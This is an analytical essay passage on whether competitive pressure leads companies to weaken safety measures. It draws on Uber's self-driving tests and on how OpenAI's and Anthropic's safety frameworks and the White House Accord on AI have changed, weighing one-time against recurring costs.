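Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the built-in system avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

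After the crash, engineers moved Uber's radars to another frequency and decided when each system would have priority. Keeping the factory braking therefore required mostly one-time engineering work, which Uber hadn't done before the crash.

Uber's own software also waited one second after detecting an emergency, because Uber was worried about false alarms. In Tempe, it recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By the end of the delay, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented the collision, and in such cases the software was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Here the cost of caution would have recurred, because the cars would have braked hard needlessly throughout the tests. Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were by then driving at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

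Competition with rivals such as Waymo could explain why Uber wanted to run more cars, but this is an inference. The NTSB didn't mention competition in its statement of probable cause. It blamed the operator's distraction and, among other factors, Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. A company with no rivals might also have wanted to halve its labour per mile. The technical conflict explains why Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, but not why it left the conflict unsolved.

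Uber stopped its road tests for nine months. When it resumed in December 2018, it kept the Volvo's automatic braking on and again put two people in each car, the second now explicitly as a back-up observer. A new camera system alerted supervisors when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in that seat. In November 2019, Uber was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It accepted a larger recurring cost than the one it had saved by removing the second person, but only after a death and after Arizona had suspended its permission to test there.

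### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company manages the most serious risks from its models. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

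OpenAI's clause explicitly permits it to relax safeguards because of competition. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, but the clause alone doesn't show that OpenAI has relaxed any safeguards, and the company has promised to announce any use of it. OpenAI continues to use and develop the framework that contains the clause, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer, overlapping document. The clause could apply to one-time precautions, such as tests of a new model, or to recurring ones, such as filters.

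The condition about overall risk becomes weaker when several companies rely on it. Suppose one reckless release raises the yearly chance of severe harm from 1% to 5%, and each company that relaxes its safeguards in response adds half a percentage point (these figures are invented). Each can fairly say that its own addition is small, but after four have relaxed their safeguards, the chance is 7%.

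### Less time for testing

The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. A review before release is a one-time cost for each model and can delay the launch, so race models imply that firms would cut it early.

A shorter review isn't necessarily weaker. OpenAI's 2025 framework combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, and automation may have let the company run as many tests in fewer days. We would need to know which checks, if any, OpenAI left out to tell whether it tested less or just tested faster. Competition is a plausible reason for the shorter review, but not a documented one.

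According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six in October 2024 because it had found that the shorter interval made teams run frequent tests at the expense of more thorough ones. That reason had nothing to do with rivals, but an outsider who saw only the new interval could easily have blamed competition.

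### Anthropic's promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten version, 3.0, on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. In it, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

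GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concludes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any existing protection. The company still promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and its researchers have since cut the classifiers' share of computation to about 1%. A very high level of security against theft, which GovAI identifies as RAND Security Level 4, became a recommendation for the industry.

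Anthropic gives competition as a reason in several places. Its policy describes a "collective action problem", in which careful developers pause while those with the weakest protections set the pace. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and also a lack of effective regulation.

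This is the best-documented link between competition and a weaker promise. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it wasn't following a rival that had already defected. Competition is also not the only possible explanation. Anthropic says that fixed lists of required controls had proved too rigid. Its plans for the highest level of security include "moonshot" research into unconventional methods, so it may have doubted that it could meet the old standard in time, however much it spent.

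A pause happens once per model, but nobody can know beforehand how long it will last. In exchange, Anthropic took on smaller, recurring duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, however many models it releases. It must also get an external review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

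The policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their protection.
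- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that the first promise requires. This may soon matter in practice, because Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expects rather than its current ones (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

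The updates since February have mostly been small. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause even when none of these promises applies. Version 3.4, from July, guaranteed that at least 200 employees would see unredacted Risk Reports, down from all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it made this change to protect sensitive information as the company grows. According to Anthropic, that version was still in force on 2 December.

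### Delays that Anthropic chose

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

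*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in the AI race. If a rival is three months behind, the delay gives up almost half of the lead. The delay is a one-time cost, but Anthropic's two staff reassignments are recurring ones. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and it is now moving more than 100 others, many of whom would otherwise be building models.

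It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. After three such models, the waiting periods will add up to the same six weeks. Each day of waiting probably delays research less than a day of halted training, because researchers can keep working with older models. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for everyone, which would exceed six weeks after just one model.

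These decisions are more consistent with the February change than they seem, because a company may accept a long delay of known length and still refuse an indefinite one. Anthropic chose the length of this delay and can end it. Under the old commitment, it might have had to wait indefinitely for safeguards that nobody yet knew how to build.

Amodei says no security incident caused the delay, but public pressure may have contributed. Nolan notes that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. The shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors didn't seem to expect the delay to cause heavy losses, though one day's price change is weak evidence.

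Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also encourage safeguards. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. His claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead is the company's own account, but competition for staff could plausibly encourage safeguards where a few skilled people can choose their employer.

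Other safeguards have arrived without a delay. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's filters. The goal was for it to match everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined, and the company met that goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had to build the system only once, but it will have to keep running it as its filters and the attacks on them change. Moonshot also acted voluntarily when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it accepted a lasting loss of ability in doing so.

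### How much did competition cause?

The table covers the cases in which a company relaxed a safeguard or gave itself permission to.

| Case | Cost avoided | Evidence that competition was the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber removes the second operator | Recurring | Inferred from its wish to run more cars |
| Uber disables the Volvo's braking | Mostly one-time | None, and a technical conflict fits |
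| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals | Either kind | Written into the clause |
| OpenAI shortens its safety reviews | One-time per model | Inferred, and automation also fits |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | One-time per model, with no fixed limit | Stated by the company |

Companies cited competition as a reason only in the two cases where they changed a written promise, and neither change switched off a safeguard already in use. Uber switched off or removed working safeguards, but nobody has documented that competition was the reason. The evidence therefore supports the claim that competition makes companies unwilling to commit to delays. There is much less evidence on whether it leads them to abandon safeguards already in use.

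Even when a company gives a reason for changing a safeguard, that doesn't prove the reason is the real one. A company may cite its rivals because that sounds better than saying the safeguard was expensive or didn't work. A company that expects lawsuits may avoid mentioning competition even if it was the cause.

Five cases from three companies are also far from a random sample. The details of Uber's programme became public because someone died and a government agency investigated. OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies, so outsiders can compare versions and see when a commitment has been weakened, which they can't do for a company that never made one. Race models predict gradual, small cuts to ongoing safeguards, such as a monitor that checks fewer conversations. These cuts would be especially easy to miss, so their absence from the table is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

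### The White House Accord

An agreement that binds every competitor should reduce the pressure on each of them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

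On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which is not legally binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

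| Obligation | Deadline | Work done once | Work that recurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Setting up the team | Salaries and daily checks |
| Outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | Choosing the auditor | Every audit after the first |
| Minimum control standards | 31 January 2027 | Writing the standards | Following and updating them |
| Board review | January 2027 | The first review | Any later reviews |

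The deadlines apply to work that companies do once. Most of the cost will come later and will depend on how often the auditors return. If an audit cost $2 million (an invented figure), yearly audits would cost a company $10 million over five years. If the company released five models a year and had each one audited, the total would be $50 million.

Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is much harder to tell a year later whether the auditor still sees everything it needs to. A company under pressure could save money by narrowing the audit without leaving the accord. Because the accord is voluntary, it would risk its reputation but not a fine. That may change, since the White House is considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

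The companies may have signed to build public confidence in the technology, a need that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House, or to avoid stricter rules. Nobody has documented that they signed to escape a race with one another. Even so, common deadlines mean that no signatory gains on another by skipping the work, though Moonshot, DeepSeek and other developers that didn't sign can still gain that way.

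The audits could also affect the companies' policies. Anthropic will match its competitors' protection only if it has strong evidence that they can all make a good safety case, and credible outside audits could provide some of that evidence. But if an audit showed that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could use that as grounds to relax its own requirements.

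Audits and board reviews don't directly limit how fast a company develops its models. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to pace frontier development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it. Amodei wants legislation that includes speed limits on using AI to build more capable AI. A legally required waiting period would delay developers with every new frontier model, but it would also apply to their domestic competitors.
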